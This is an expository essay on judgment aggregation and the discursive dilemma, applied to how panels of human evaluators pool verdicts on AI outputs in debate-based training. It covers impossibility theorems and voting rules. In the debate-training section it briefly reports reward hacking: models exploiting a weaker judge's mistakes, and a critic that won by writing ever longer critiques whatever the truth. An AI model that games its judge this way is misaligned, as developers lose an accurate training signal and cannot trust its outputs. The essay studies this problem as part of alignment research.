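# Judgment aggregation and the discursive dilemma in pooling human verdicts on AI outputs

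## How a panel of evaluators can contradict itself

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected claims into one set of judgments. Its best-known problem is the discursive dilemma, in which a group that takes a majority vote on each claim ends up contradicting itself, even though each member's judgments are consistent. Legal scholars first described the problem in courts where several judges sit together, and philosophers then showed that it can arise in any group that gives reasons for its decisions. It also matters to people who build and test AI systems, because they rely on human evaluators to judge whether an output is right, and evaluators disagree.

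Suppose two AI systems debate whether a patch, a proposed change to a program's code, is ready to merge into the main code. One argues that it is, and the other that it isn't. Three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, read the debate and act as judges. They agree that the patch is ready to merge (claim C) exactly when it fixes the bug that users reported (claim P) and breaks nothing else (claim Q). Ana thinks the patch does both. Ben thinks it fixes the bug but breaks another feature. Cleo thinks it breaks nothing else but doesn't fix the bug.

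| | P: fixes the reported bug | Q: breaks nothing else | C: ready to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 |

Ana, Ben and Cleo each give three consistent answers, but the three answers in the bottom row contradict one another. According to that row, the patch fixes the bug and breaks nothing else but is not ready, even though "ready" means only that the patch fixes the bug and breaks nothing else.

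The table illustrates every basic term in the theory. C is a *compound claim* because its truth is settled by the truth of simpler claims, its *premises* P and Q. The judgment on C is the *verdict* (most writers call it the conclusion). The *agenda* is the full list of claims the panel must judge, together with their negations: P, not-P, Q, not-Q, C and not-C. The three judges' rows of answers make up a *profile*. Since the answers on P and Q settle the answer on C, only four different rows are possible for a judge who reasons correctly.

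An *aggregation rule* turns every possible profile into one set of panel judgments. Majority voting on each claim separately is an aggregation rule, and so is always adopting Ana's judgments. A set of judgments is *complete* if, for every claim on the agenda, it includes the claim or its negation, and *consistent* if all its judgments could be true together. Majority voting on each claim turns the profile above into {P, Q, not-C}, which is complete but not consistent. If the panel withdrew its judgment on Q, the remaining set {P, not-C} would be consistent, since a patch can fix the bug and still be unready, but incomplete.

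The majority verdicts in the bottom row contradict each other because different majorities accept P and Q. Ana and Ben accept P, Ana and Cleo accept Q, and only Ana accepts both. If a share *p* of the panel accepts P and a share *q* accepts Q, the share that accepts both can be as low as *p* + *q* − 1, but no lower. When two thirds of the panel accept each premise, that minimum is one third, which here is Ana alone. A majority for C is certain only when *p* + *q* is greater than 3/2, for example when four fifths of the panel accept each premise.

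The more premises a compound claim has, the smaller the share of the panel that might accept all of them, even if support for each premise stays the same. If the claim has *k* premises and a share *s* of the panel accepts each one, the share that accepts all of them can be as low as 1 − *k*(1 − *s*), or zero if that number is negative. With three premises and two-thirds support for each, it can be zero. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example of this. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different premise, so all three reject the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each premise.

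A compound claim that needs only one of its premises to be true can lead to the same contradiction. If the panel votes on whether the patch is faulty, meaning that it either leaves the bug in place or breaks something else, Ben and Cleo both say yes. But they see different faults, so each fault gets only one vote out of three, and the panel judges the patch faulty while rejecting both possible faults.

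### Courts, committees and the name of the problem

A panel can avoid the contradiction by counting votes on only some of the claims. Under *verdict-only voting*, it takes a majority vote only on C and concludes that the patch is not ready. Under *premise-based voting*, it takes majority votes on P and Q, derives C logically from the results, and concludes that the patch is ready. The same judges hold the same opinions in both cases, so whether the patch goes in depends on which method the panel uses.

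The American legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986) came upon this choice in appeal courts. In *Unpacking the Court*, they complained that theories of legal judgment dealt with a judge deciding alone, although the courts those theories discussed nearly always sit in panels. They describe a defendant who asks an appeal court to overturn his conviction on either of two grounds, that the police coerced his confession or that the court selected the jury improperly. One judge accepts the first ground, another accepts the second, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes on each ground separately, the conviction stands, though two of the three judges think the trial was defective. Kornhauser and Sager found this result unfair, because each of those two judges would have overturned the conviction if she had sat alone. But they also thought that voting on each issue separately may make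 it easier for a court to treat later cases on the same issue alike.

Kornhauser and Sager devoted *The One and the Many* (1993) to this problem, which they named the doctrinal paradox. They argued that neither way of counting is always better, and that a court that notices the paradox should hold a "metavote" on which method to use in the case at hand. Its members would first discuss questions such as whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more and whether the issues are independent of each other.

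The example that later writers repeat most is a contract case. List and Pettit trace it to the 1993 article, and Kornhauser and Sager, who invented it, present it again in *The Many as One* (2004). A plaintiff wins only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds both, another finds a contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no contract. These findings follow the same pattern as Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's rows, so the plaintiff wins each issue by two to one but loses the case by two to one. Kornhauser and Sager add that the pattern can arise in any group of three or more people whose decision breaks down into at least two smaller ones.

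The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem beyond the courtroom and renamed it. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) explains that he prefers "discursive" because the problem needs no legal doctrine, only a group that makes judgments on the basis of reasons, and "dilemma" because the group faces a hard choice and there is no paradox in the strict sense. He was concerned with deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should reason together about the common good before they vote. Its defenders had not said whether they wanted each citizen or the group as a whole to reason consistently. Pettit pointed out that ordinary meeting procedure already forces the choice. A private ballot on the final question leaves the reasoning to individuals, while a chairperson who calls for a show of hands on each consideration and then announces what follows imposes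 it on the group.

Pettit also noticed that a group can restore consistency by keeping its verdict and giving up a premise. In the patch case, the panel could stand by "not ready" and reverse its judgment on P or on Q. The votes provide no basis for choosing between them, since both premises have two-to-one support.

List and Pettit then stated the conflict in general terms. A group wants its judgments to reflect its members' views on each question and to be rational taken together, but it cannot always have both. They proved that this problem affects not only majority voting but every aggregation rule that shares certain features with it. They also observed that the problem can arise when a group votes on related questions at different times. In their example, a political party resolves in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must vote on whether to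 cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier resolutions constrain the answer. A panel of evaluators is in the same position if it approves P in one round of review and Q in the next. When the panel is later asked for a verdict on the patch, only one answer is consistent with its earlier votes, and two of the three evaluators may reject it.

### How AI debate works

The patch example extends this result from courts and committees to AI debate. This extension is derived from the general theory, and it depends on what judges do in an AI debate and what happens to their decisions afterwards.

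Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. People can teach a machine some tasks by demonstration, such as labelling a photograph. They cannot perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise a good performance. In a third kind of task, a person cannot tell good work from bad even after seeing it, because the work is too hard to follow or has a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be wrong in ways that are just as hard to spot. The first system therefore needs a chance to reply, and the exchange continues until the dispute comes down to something a person can settle.

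In the simplest version of the game, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. One human judge reads the question, answers and statements, and decides which system said the most true and useful things. This decision becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. The systems train by playing against each other. After training, the developer needs only the opening answers, since the purpose of the debates is to make the training signal accurate.

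Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have compared every destination and might not have thought of the passport, but she can decide the last point in the exchange. If both systems play well, she can tell from that point who was right at the start. Similarly, an amateur who could never find the best move in a game of Go can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

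"AI safety via debate" states the assumption behind all of this, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and treats it as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The paper also gives a mathematical analogy. Let *H* be a judge who can quickly check a statement and answer yes or no. Without help, *H* can settle a question *q* only by computing *H*(*q*). If one system may offer an argument *x*, the question becomes whether there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) is yes. If a second system may reply with *y*, it becomes whether there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is yes for every *y*. Each further turn allows the same limited judge to settle harder questions. With perfect play and a number of turns polynomial in the size of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using an amount of memory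 polynomial in the size of the problem. The paper stresses that this is an analogy and that practical machine learning is not expected to reach so far.

In this mathematics, the judge is a single function, *H*, with a single output. A panel replaces *H* with several functions and a rule for combining their outputs, so the rule becomes part of the judge that the two systems are trying to persuade. In the patch debate, the system arguing for merging loses under verdict-only voting and wins under premise-based voting. The choice of voting method would therefore determine which system's behaviour the training reinforces.

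The game also affects how much the judges know about each premise. A debate of this kind follows one line of argument, so if the second system attacks only Q, the transcript may contain little about P. Ana, Ben and Cleo must then judge P from their own reading of the code. Other designs make the premises explicit by splitting a claim into sub-claims.

For several years, most experiments on debate tested how well judges did when they read arguments, and few trained the debaters themselves. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports training debaters at Google DeepMind with large, capable models. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an AI model deliberately weaker than the one in training. One debater, Alice, wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, the other, Bob, argued that it was wrong, and the judge decided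 whether Alice's final answer was correct. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure results.

They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes and stops getting better at the task. This happened when Alice trained without a critic: her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob as her critic, accuracy rose to a slightly higher peak and stayed there. The best accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it, against 77.3 percent for a model trained directly on the true answers. Debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between training without debate and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues call the absolute gain small and put more weight on the fact that accuracy did not decline. On tasks where nobody has the true answers, a developer cannot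 see when accuracy peaks and so cannot know when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. Without a limit, he wrote more and more and won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a real error. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues at about the same time also raised accuracy but ended with a critic that exploited the judge. They point out that the problems in that experiment were easier and that the starting model could already solve most of them, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. The evidence for debate training is encouraging, but it comes from mathematics problems with AI judges and depends on rules that keep the game balanced.

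Even this experiment pools verdicts, because the researchers sampled the judge eight times for each debate and set Alice's reward to the share of decisions in her favour. If six favoured her, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. This is a form of verdict-only voting that keeps the margin. Applied to the verdicts of Ana, Ben and Cleo, it would give one third of the reward to the system that argued for merging and two thirds to its opponent. Majority votes on P and Q would give the whole reward to the system that argued for merging.

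### Why pooling human verdicts is an open question

Human panels may still be needed when an AI judge supplies the reward in training. In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers want AI judges because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and no person can read that fast enough to supply a reward. They expect people to design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the procedure. An audit is still a human verdict on an AI output, and when the audit is important, it makes sense to ask several people.

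Human verdicts can also enter one step earlier, as training data for a model that predicts what a human judge would decide. Irving and colleagues suggested training such a model because they expected human time to be too scarce to judge every debate. If several people judge the same debate and disagree, the developer must choose which answer the model should learn. That choice is an aggregation rule, even if the developer considers it data cleaning.

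The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, wants researchers to work on pooling human ratings. *Cognitive Science*, the part of its research agenda on human supervision, asks whether pooling several raters' responses, weighted by each rater's confidence, would improve alignment, which means getting an AI system to produce outputs that are in fact good. The weighting could discount individual answers a rater felt unsure about, or discount all answers from raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. AISI also asks whether raters do better when they discuss an output before rating it, and whether giving them more time to reflect is worth the training data lost to slower work.

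Each of these questions is about how to combine people's ratings of an output. When the rating concerns a compound claim, there is also a choice between combining verdicts and combining judgments on the premises. Confidence complicates that choice. List and Pettit define a judgment as all or nothing, unlike a credence, which is a degree of belief. The table at the start records judgments, so it would look the same if Ben were barely persuaded that the patch breaks something while Cleo was nearly certain that the bug remains. A panel that weighted its votes by confidence would treat those two answers very differently.

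Some of the institute's researchers think the subject has had too little attention. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgments enter every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to overseeing systems in use, but few people have examined the cognitive and social properties of those judgments. The bottlenecks they name include people's limited ability to verify expert work, which debate addresses, and values that are plural and contested. Disagreement about values within a panel may differ from disagreement about a bug.

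### Judgments and preferences

Kornhauser and Sager distinguished preferences from judgments in 1986. Someone who says she prefers meat to fish speaks only for herself and has the final say, so another person can prefer fish without either being mistaken. But if she says that meat is healthier than fish, she is making a claim that others ought to accept if it is true. If another person says the opposite, at least one of them is wrong, and both have a reason to reconsider. In Kornhauser and Sager's example, two people multiply 121 by 11 and get 1321 and 1331, and both should check their arithmetic. Likewise, Ben's belief that the patch damages another feature gives Ana a reason to recheck the code.

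Pooling preferences calls for a different standard from pooling judgments. When a parent lets three children vote between a film and miniature golf, the vote succeeds if it faithfully reflects what the children want. The organisers of a horse race might ask three stewards whether one jockey improperly cut off another. Those votes are useful only as evidence of what happened on the track, so the standard is accuracy.

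A group's preferences can show the same pattern as the patch table without doing any harm. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia prefers the bistro and Lisa prefers the rib restaurant, both because of the food. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food, but she wants to choose by distance, and the bistro is closer. Two of the three think that food quality should decide, and two think that the rib restaurant's food is better, yet two want to go to the bistro. They should go to the bistro, because the group doesn't need consistent reasons for choosing where to eat.

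Evaluations of AI outputs often blur this distinction. A rater who chooses the better of two answers seems to be stating a preference, and AISI itself writes of raters who "express preferences". But it also assumes that the outputs have a quality that one could in principle know, even if nobody can see it immediately. On that assumption, the raters are closer to the stewards than to the children. If they were asked instead which of two poems they enjoy more, the dilemma would matter little, as in the dinner example.

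Questions of value can call for judgments rather than preferences. Kornhauser and Sager argue that a person who believes every human life has equal worth thinks those who deny it are wrong, which makes her belief a judgment. An answer can also be right without describing the physical world. The score in a street basketball game is correct or incorrect only because the players share a set of rules. An evaluation guideline can likewise make it correct or incorrect to call an output "harmless", provided the evaluators read the guideline the same way. If Ben counts a slower program as a broken one and Ana does not, they are answering different questions about Q, and the panel should settle what the claim means before counting votes.

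Once Ana, Ben and Cleo agree on what the three claims mean, the patch either fixes the bug or does not, and it either breaks something else or does not. In none of these cases are P and Q true and C false, so the panel must report at least one falsehood if it reports its majority view on every claim.

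## Why no voting rule meets every reasonable condition

Majority voting on each claim fails on the votes of Ana, Ben and Cleo, but a panel could combine its votes in many other ways. It could require two thirds for acceptance, for instance, or let a minority decide. The theorem of List and Pettit covers these rules too. It applies to every panel of two or more people whose agenda contains two logically unconnected claims P and Q, the compound claim "P and Q", and its negation:

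*No aggregation rule satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity and always gives the panel a complete and consistent set of judgments.*

Let *X* be the agenda, and let *A*ᵢ be the set of claims that evaluator *i* accepts, with evaluators numbered 1 to *n*. An aggregation rule *F* turns each profile (*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) into a set of panel judgments *F*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ).

### The conditions

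*Universal domain* means that the rule produces a result whatever consistent answers the evaluators give. Formally, *F* has a value for every profile in which each *A*ᵢ is complete and consistent. A developer combining evaluators' answers may send back a form that contradicts itself, but may not discard a batch of consistent forms because of how they disagree with each other.

*Complete and consistent output* requires *F*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) to have the same two properties. The pipeline's final record then has an answer in every field and implies no contradiction. List and Pettit define consistency more weakly, requiring only that a set never contain both a claim and its negation. The set {P, Q, not-C} would pass that test, so they also require *deductive closure*, which means that the set contains every claim on the agenda that follows from its members. Together, the two requirements amount to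 consistency in the ordinary sense.

*Anonymity* means that no evaluator's vote counts for more than another's, so the result stays the same if the developer shuffles the names on the forms. Formally, *F*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) = *F*(*A*π(1), …, *A*π(*n*)) for every reordering π of the evaluators. This rules out giving a senior reviewer a casting vote. It also rules out discounting raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy, an approach AISI wants researchers to study. Equal weight is easy to defend among citizens, who each have a claim to be heard, but harder to defend on a panel whose purpose is accuracy if some members have much better records than others.

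*Systematicity* means that the panel's judgment on each claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim. Formally, there is a single function *f* from lists of *n* zeros and ones to {0, 1} such that, for every profile and every φ in *X*, the panel accepts φ exactly when *f*(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1. Here δᵢ(φ) is 1 if evaluator *i* accepts φ and 0 otherwise. Under this condition, the pipeline would apply the same formula to every field, using only the answers in that field.

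List and Pettit acknowledge that systematicity is the most demanding condition. It prevents a developer from requiring a unanimous yes for "breaks nothing else" but only a simple majority for "fixes the reported bug". Because negations are also claims on the agenda, it also rules out a default answer. If two yes votes out of three are enough to accept Q, two no votes must be enough to accept not-Q. But many rules besides majority voting satisfy both anonymity and systematicity, including a two-thirds threshold, a unanimity requirement and a rule that sides with the minority.

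### The proof

The opening example is enough to prove the theorem for three people, because P, Q and not-C each have two supporters in it. Systematicity means that the panel's judgment on a claim depends only on who supports it, and anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters. The rule must therefore accept all three claims or none of them.

If the panel accepts P, Q and not-C, its judgments are inconsistent. If it accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept not-P, not-Q and C, which is also inconsistent because C is true only if P and Q are. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so no voting rule can satisfy all the conditions.

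List and Pettit extend the proof to larger odd panels by adding evaluators in pairs. One member of each pair accepts P, Q and C, and the other rejects all three. Each pair adds one supporter each to P, Q and not-C, so these three claims still have equal support, with (*n* + 1)/2 supporters each. On a panel of five, each has three supporters, and the rule again has to accept all of the claims or none.

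Panels with an even number of members fail for a simpler reason. If a fourth evaluator agrees with Ana, two people accept C and two accept not-C. The rule must accept both or neither, so the panel contradicts itself or gives no answer. A tie-breaking convention such as "a tie means not ready" would solve this, but it treats C differently from its negation and so violates systematicity. List and Pettit note that the theorem would be unsurprising if it depended on ties, which is why the case of odd-numbered panels matters.

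The theorem shows only that each rule fails on at least one profile, not how often real panels produce such a profile.

### Letting each claim have its own rule

Systematicity may seem to cause the impossibility, since a developer may have good reasons to set a stricter standard for some claims than for others. A weaker condition, *independence*, allows the standard to differ from claim to claim but still requires the panel's judgment on each claim to depend only on the evaluators' judgments on that claim. Formally, if the same evaluators accept φ in two profiles, the panel accepts φ in both or in neither.

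To find which independent rules the patch agenda allows, we assume universal domain, complete and consistent output, and *unanimity preservation*, which means that if all the evaluators submit identical forms, the panel adopts that form. A group *wins* for a claim if the panel accepts the claim when exactly the members of that group accept it.

Suppose the people who accept P are exactly the group *S*, and the people who accept Q are exactly the group *T*. Then the people who accept C are those in both groups, *S* ∩ *T*. A consistent and complete panel accepts C exactly when it accepts both P and Q. So *S* ∩ *T* wins for C exactly when *S* wins for P and *T* wins for Q.

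Now let *T* be the whole panel, which wins for Q by unanimity preservation. Then *S* wins for C exactly when it wins for P. Exchanging P and Q in this argument gives the same result for Q, so the same groups win for all three claims. The overlap of any two winning groups also wins. Any group *S*′ that contains a winning group *S* wins too, because *S* is the overlap of *S* and *S*′ and can win only if *S*′ does.

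Let *M* be the overlap of all the winning groups. *M* wins, and it has at least one member, because the panel rejects P, Q and C when everyone does. The winning groups are therefore exactly those that contain *M*. The panel accepts P, Q or C if every member of *M* accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation.

Economists call such a rule *oligarchic* and the members of *M* oligarchs. Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, proved that only oligarchic rules are possible on this agenda under slightly different assumptions. These assumptions require that extra support for a claim never lead the panel to drop it (*monotonicity*) and that every consistent and complete set of judgments be the outcome of some profile. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, proved a corresponding result without assuming monotonicity.

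On the agenda of P, Q and "P and Q", independence therefore doesn't force a dictatorship. If *M* is the whole panel, the rule treats all evaluators equally and its judgments are always consistent, but each evaluator has a veto. On the opening profile it rejects P, Q and C, although two of the three evaluators accept each premise. If one evaluator on a panel of a hundred doubted that the patch fixes the bug, the panel would report that it doesn't. If *M* consists of Ana and Ben, Cleo's answers never count, and the panel accepts P while rejecting Q and C. If *M* is Ana alone, she is a *dictator*, meaning that the panel always adopts her judgments.

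If systematicity is required again, only dictatorships remain. Whenever two members of *M* disagree about P, neither P nor not-P has the support of all of *M*. A rule that treated the two claims alike would have to reject both, which would make its output incomplete, so *M* can have only one member. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) proves a general version of this result for a large class of agendas. Under universal domain, complete and consistent output, and systematicity, the only possible rules are to always follow one person or to always adopt the opposite of that person's judgments. The second rule fails on the patch agenda because reversing Ben's answers gives not-P, Q and C, which are inconsistent. The impossibility in List and Pettit's theorem therefore holds even if a panel only wants to avoid a dictator and makes no stronger demand for equality.

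### When majority voting is safe

Some agendas cause no trouble, and whether one does depends on the size of its *minimal inconsistent sets*. A set of claims is minimal inconsistent if its members can't all be true together but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. {P, Q, not-C} is such a set, since the three claims can't all be true but any two of them can. The patch agenda also has smaller ones, such as {not-P, C} and each claim paired with its negation.

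For a panel with an odd number of members, at least three, majority voting on each claim is guaranteed to give consistent verdicts exactly when no minimal inconsistent set contains more than two claims. Two-claim sets cause no inconsistency because any two majorities of the same panel share at least one person. If majorities accepted both claims in such a set, that person would have accepted both and contradicted herself, but universal domain admits only evaluators whose judgments are consistent.

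The protection disappears when the set has three or more claims. Suppose the panel splits into three groups, each smaller than half, and each group accepts every claim in the set except one, with a different exception for each group. Each evaluator is consistent, because leaving out any one claim makes the set consistent. Yet each claim in the set has majority support. Dietrich and List use the same construction in one step of their 2005 proof. The votes of Ana, Ben and Cleo are an example, where Cleo leaves out P, Ben leaves out Q and Ana leaves out not-C.

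A developer can use this to test a questionnaire. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe describe the safe agendas as those in which every logical link is an implication with a single claim as its condition. A rating scale is safe in this sense, because an output that earns at least four points also earns at least three. Suppose five evaluators give an output 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5 points. A majority accepts "at least three" and a majority rejects "at least four", so the panel's grade is 3, the median. But if the questionnaire adds a rule that an output passes when it scores at least four for accuracy and at least three for clarity, two claims together imply a third, and the dilemma becomes possible again.

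### Which agendas leave only a dictator

The unanimity rule still works on the patch agenda because the verdict simply joins the premises with "and". Nehring and Puppe consider agendas with logically independent premises and one verdict that depends on all of them. They show that non-dictatorial rules exist for such an agenda exactly when only one combination of answers on the premises makes the verdict true, or only one makes it false. "P and Q" meets this condition because it is true only when both premises are true. "P or Q" also meets it, because it is false only when both premises are false.

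A small change to the merging policy can make it fail the test. For example, a policy might count a patch as ready if it fixes the bug and either breaks nothing else or is easy to undo. Three of the eight combinations of answers make "ready" true and five make it false, so only dictatorships remain. Adding a second verdict can have the same effect, as when the panel must judge both whether the patch is ready (P and Q) and whether it is worth keeping as a draft (P or Q). A unanimity rule for "and" rejects a premise whenever anyone objects, while a unanimity rule for "or" accepts a premise whenever anyone agrees. Each works alone, but no panel of two or more can apply both to the same premises. Nehring and Puppe also allow premises to constrain one another, as grades on a scale do. Non-dictatorial rules are then possible only if the premises are in effect independent.

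Nehring and Puppe's test assumes monotonicity, which matters for some agendas. Let P be "the test suite passes", Q "the patch works" and C "the test suite gives the right result". C is true when P and Q are both true or both false, so these claims fail the test, and every monotonic rule is a dictatorship. But three evaluators could accept each claim when one or all three of them accept it, and reject it when none or two do. This rule is consistent on every profile and has no dictator, but it is absurd because a second vote for a claim turns acceptance into rejection. Nehring and Puppe say they know of no interesting method that satisfies independence without being monotonic.

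Dokow and Holzman's *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (2010) identifies exactly which agendas, in general, allow only dictatorships, without assuming monotonicity. Dietrich and List independently proved that these agendas allow only dictatorships. For a panel of at least three members, dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy universal domain, complete and consistent output, independence and unanimity preservation exactly when the agenda has two properties.

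One property, *total blockedness*, concerns chains of inference. A claim *conditionally entails* another if it implies the other when certain further claims on the agenda are held fixed. Those further claims must be compatible with the first claim and with the negation of the second. For example, P conditionally entails not-Q when not-C is held fixed, because a patch that fixes the bug but isn't ready must break something. An agenda is totally blocked if a chain of such steps leads from every claim to every other. The patch agenda is not totally blocked, because a chain that starts from not-P, not-Q or not-C reaches only other negative claims. This leaves room for a rule that makes "no" the default.

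An agenda has the other property, *even-number negatability*, if negating an even number of members of some minimal inconsistent set makes that set consistent. The patch agenda has this property because {not-P, not-Q, not-C} is consistent. The test-suite agenda lacks it, which is why the odd-number rule works there.

*Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) extends these results to rules that need not preserve unanimity. Filmus has also formalised the main proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

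### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

The oldest example of inconsistent majority verdicts involves rankings and has the same structure. Suppose the three evaluators rank AI outputs *x*, *y* and *z* from best to worst. Ana's ranking is *x*, *y*, *z*; Ben's is *y*, *z*, *x*; and Cleo's is *z*, *x*, *y*.

| | *x* is better than *y* | *y* is better than *z* | *z* is better than *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no |
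| Ben | no | yes | yes |
| Cleo | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 |

The majority ranking is circular, a pattern called a *Condorcet cycle* after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it. The three claims at the top of the table form a minimal inconsistent set, and each evaluator rejects a different one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the corresponding impossibility theorem for rankings. With three or more options, a rule must be a dictatorship if it produces a group ranking from every possible profile of individual rankings, ranks *x* above *y* whenever everyone does, and ranks *x* and *y* based only on how individuals rank those two.

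In their 2005 article, Dietrich and List derive Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties from their own result on judgments. They put every claim of the form "*x* is better than *y*" on the agenda and treat the logic of rankings as background knowledge that all evaluators share. For example, if *x* is better than *y* and *y* better than *z*, then *x* is better than *z*. Arrow's conditions then become universal domain, complete and consistent output, unanimity preservation and independence.

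This agenda is on the dictatorial side of the boundary because it is both totally blocked and even-number negatable. It is totally blocked because three steps lead from a claim to its opposite. "*x* is better than *y*" entails "*x* is better than *z*", given that *y* is better than *z*. That claim entails "*y* is better than *z*", given that *y* is better than *x*, which entails "*y* is better than *x*", given that *z* is better than *x*. Exchanging *x* and *y* in these steps leads back to the original claim. The agenda is even-number negatable because reversing the first two claims in the cycle produces an ordinary ranking with *z* first and *x* last.

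Under Arrow's conditions, a panel that ranks three outputs by pairwise comparisons can therefore use only a dictatorship, whereas a panel that judges the patch can use a unanimity rule. The derivation treats "better" as a matter of judgment, which suits quality ratings but may not suit personal tastes. Dietrich and List suspect that a derivation in the other direction, from judgments to preferences, would be hard to construct, because the claims on an agenda are not mutually exclusive options that a person could rank.

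### Was independence worth having?

All of these results assume independence, which faces a serious objection. P and Q are the reasons for accepting or rejecting C. No one would ask Ana to judge whether the patch is ready without considering whether it fixes the bug, and by the same reasoning the panel should not have to ignore its members' answers on P and Q when it settles C. If independence is a mistake, its conflict with the other conditions matters little.

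*The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation* (Pivato, 2008) strengthens the objection with an example. Two jurors want to know whether a point lies in the south-west quarter of a square. One knows that it lies in the western half, and the other knows that it lies in the southern half. Each gives a probability of one half, so any weighted average of their answers is also one half. If they shared what they know, they would be certain that the point is in the south-west quarter, but a rule that uses only their answers to the question loses the evidence behind them.

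The objection is right about accuracy, which doesn't require a panel to judge each claim in isolation. Dietrich and List themselves call the independence condition debatable, and they think their theorems matter mainly because they show which conditions a panel has to relax. But independence has practical advantages that a panel should consider before giving it up.

Suppose the panel uses premise-based voting, and Cleo still votes no on C but changes her reasons. She now thinks, like Ben, that the patch fixes the bug but breaks something else. Only Ana now supports Q, so the panel's verdict changes from "ready" to "not ready" even though nobody has changed their vote on C. The votes on C alone therefore don't determine the panel's decision. Independence rules this out. It is also necessary for protecting the result against strategic voting and against manipulation of the list of claims.

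A panel that gives up independence also has to choose a method. It may derive the conclusion from the votes on the premises, or look for the consistent set of answers closest to the votes, and these methods can give different results. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another. For a panel that aims for accuracy, independence is best seen as an optional safeguard, and the case for keeping it depends on how likely someone is to exploit its absence.

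The conflict persists even when evaluators report probabilities. Pivato describes three jurors who judge a claim P, the conditional "if P, then Q", and Q. Their average probabilities are 67, 67 and 33 percent. These are coherent as probabilities, but rounding them to yes or no gives yes, yes and no, which is the discursive dilemma again.

Averaging also distorts how claims are related. Suppose one evaluator gives P and Q probabilities of 0.9 each, another gives them 0.1 each, and both regard the premises as independent. They then give C probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01. The averages are 0.5 for P, 0.5 for Q and 0.41 for C, but if P and Q were independent at those averages, C would have a probability of only 0.25. Pivato reports that the only weighted average that always preserves independence gives all the weight to one person.

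### What each way out gives up

A panel can avoid the theorem's result only by relaxing at least one of its conditions. List and Pettit classified the options by the condition each one relaxes, and later writers have added more.

Relaxing universal domain means relying on some order in the evaluators' disagreements. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that one such pattern, *unidimensional alignment*, is sufficient for consistent majority judgments. Evaluators are aligned if they can be ordered from left to right so that, for every claim, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. In an aligned panel with an odd number of members, the person in the middle belongs to the majority on every claim, so the majority judgments match that person's and are consistent. Ana, Ben and Cleo can't be ordered this way.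 Ana agrees with Ben on P and with Cleo on Q, so she would have to stand in the middle, but then the two people who reject C would be on either side of her. Discussion might bring a panel into alignment, but a pipeline still needs a way to process the forms when it doesn't.

Other solutions change the voting rule itself. In *The Condorcet set*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011) study the consistent sets of judgments that cannot agree with the majority on one more claim without disagreeing with it on a claim where they now agree. The patch agenda has three such sets, because the panel can restore consistency by reversing its judgment on P, on Q or on C.

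The table applies each way out to the votes of Ana, Ben and Cleo. The supermajority rule uses List and Pettit's threshold, which is more than two thirds when there are three claims.

| Way out | Condition given up | Result for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Use majority voting only when the evaluators are aligned | Universal domain | None, because the profile is not aligned |
| Follow one evaluator | Anonymity | "Ready" if Ana decides, "not ready" if Ben or Cleo does |
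| Vote on the premises and derive the verdict | Systematicity, and independence for C | P, Q, ready |
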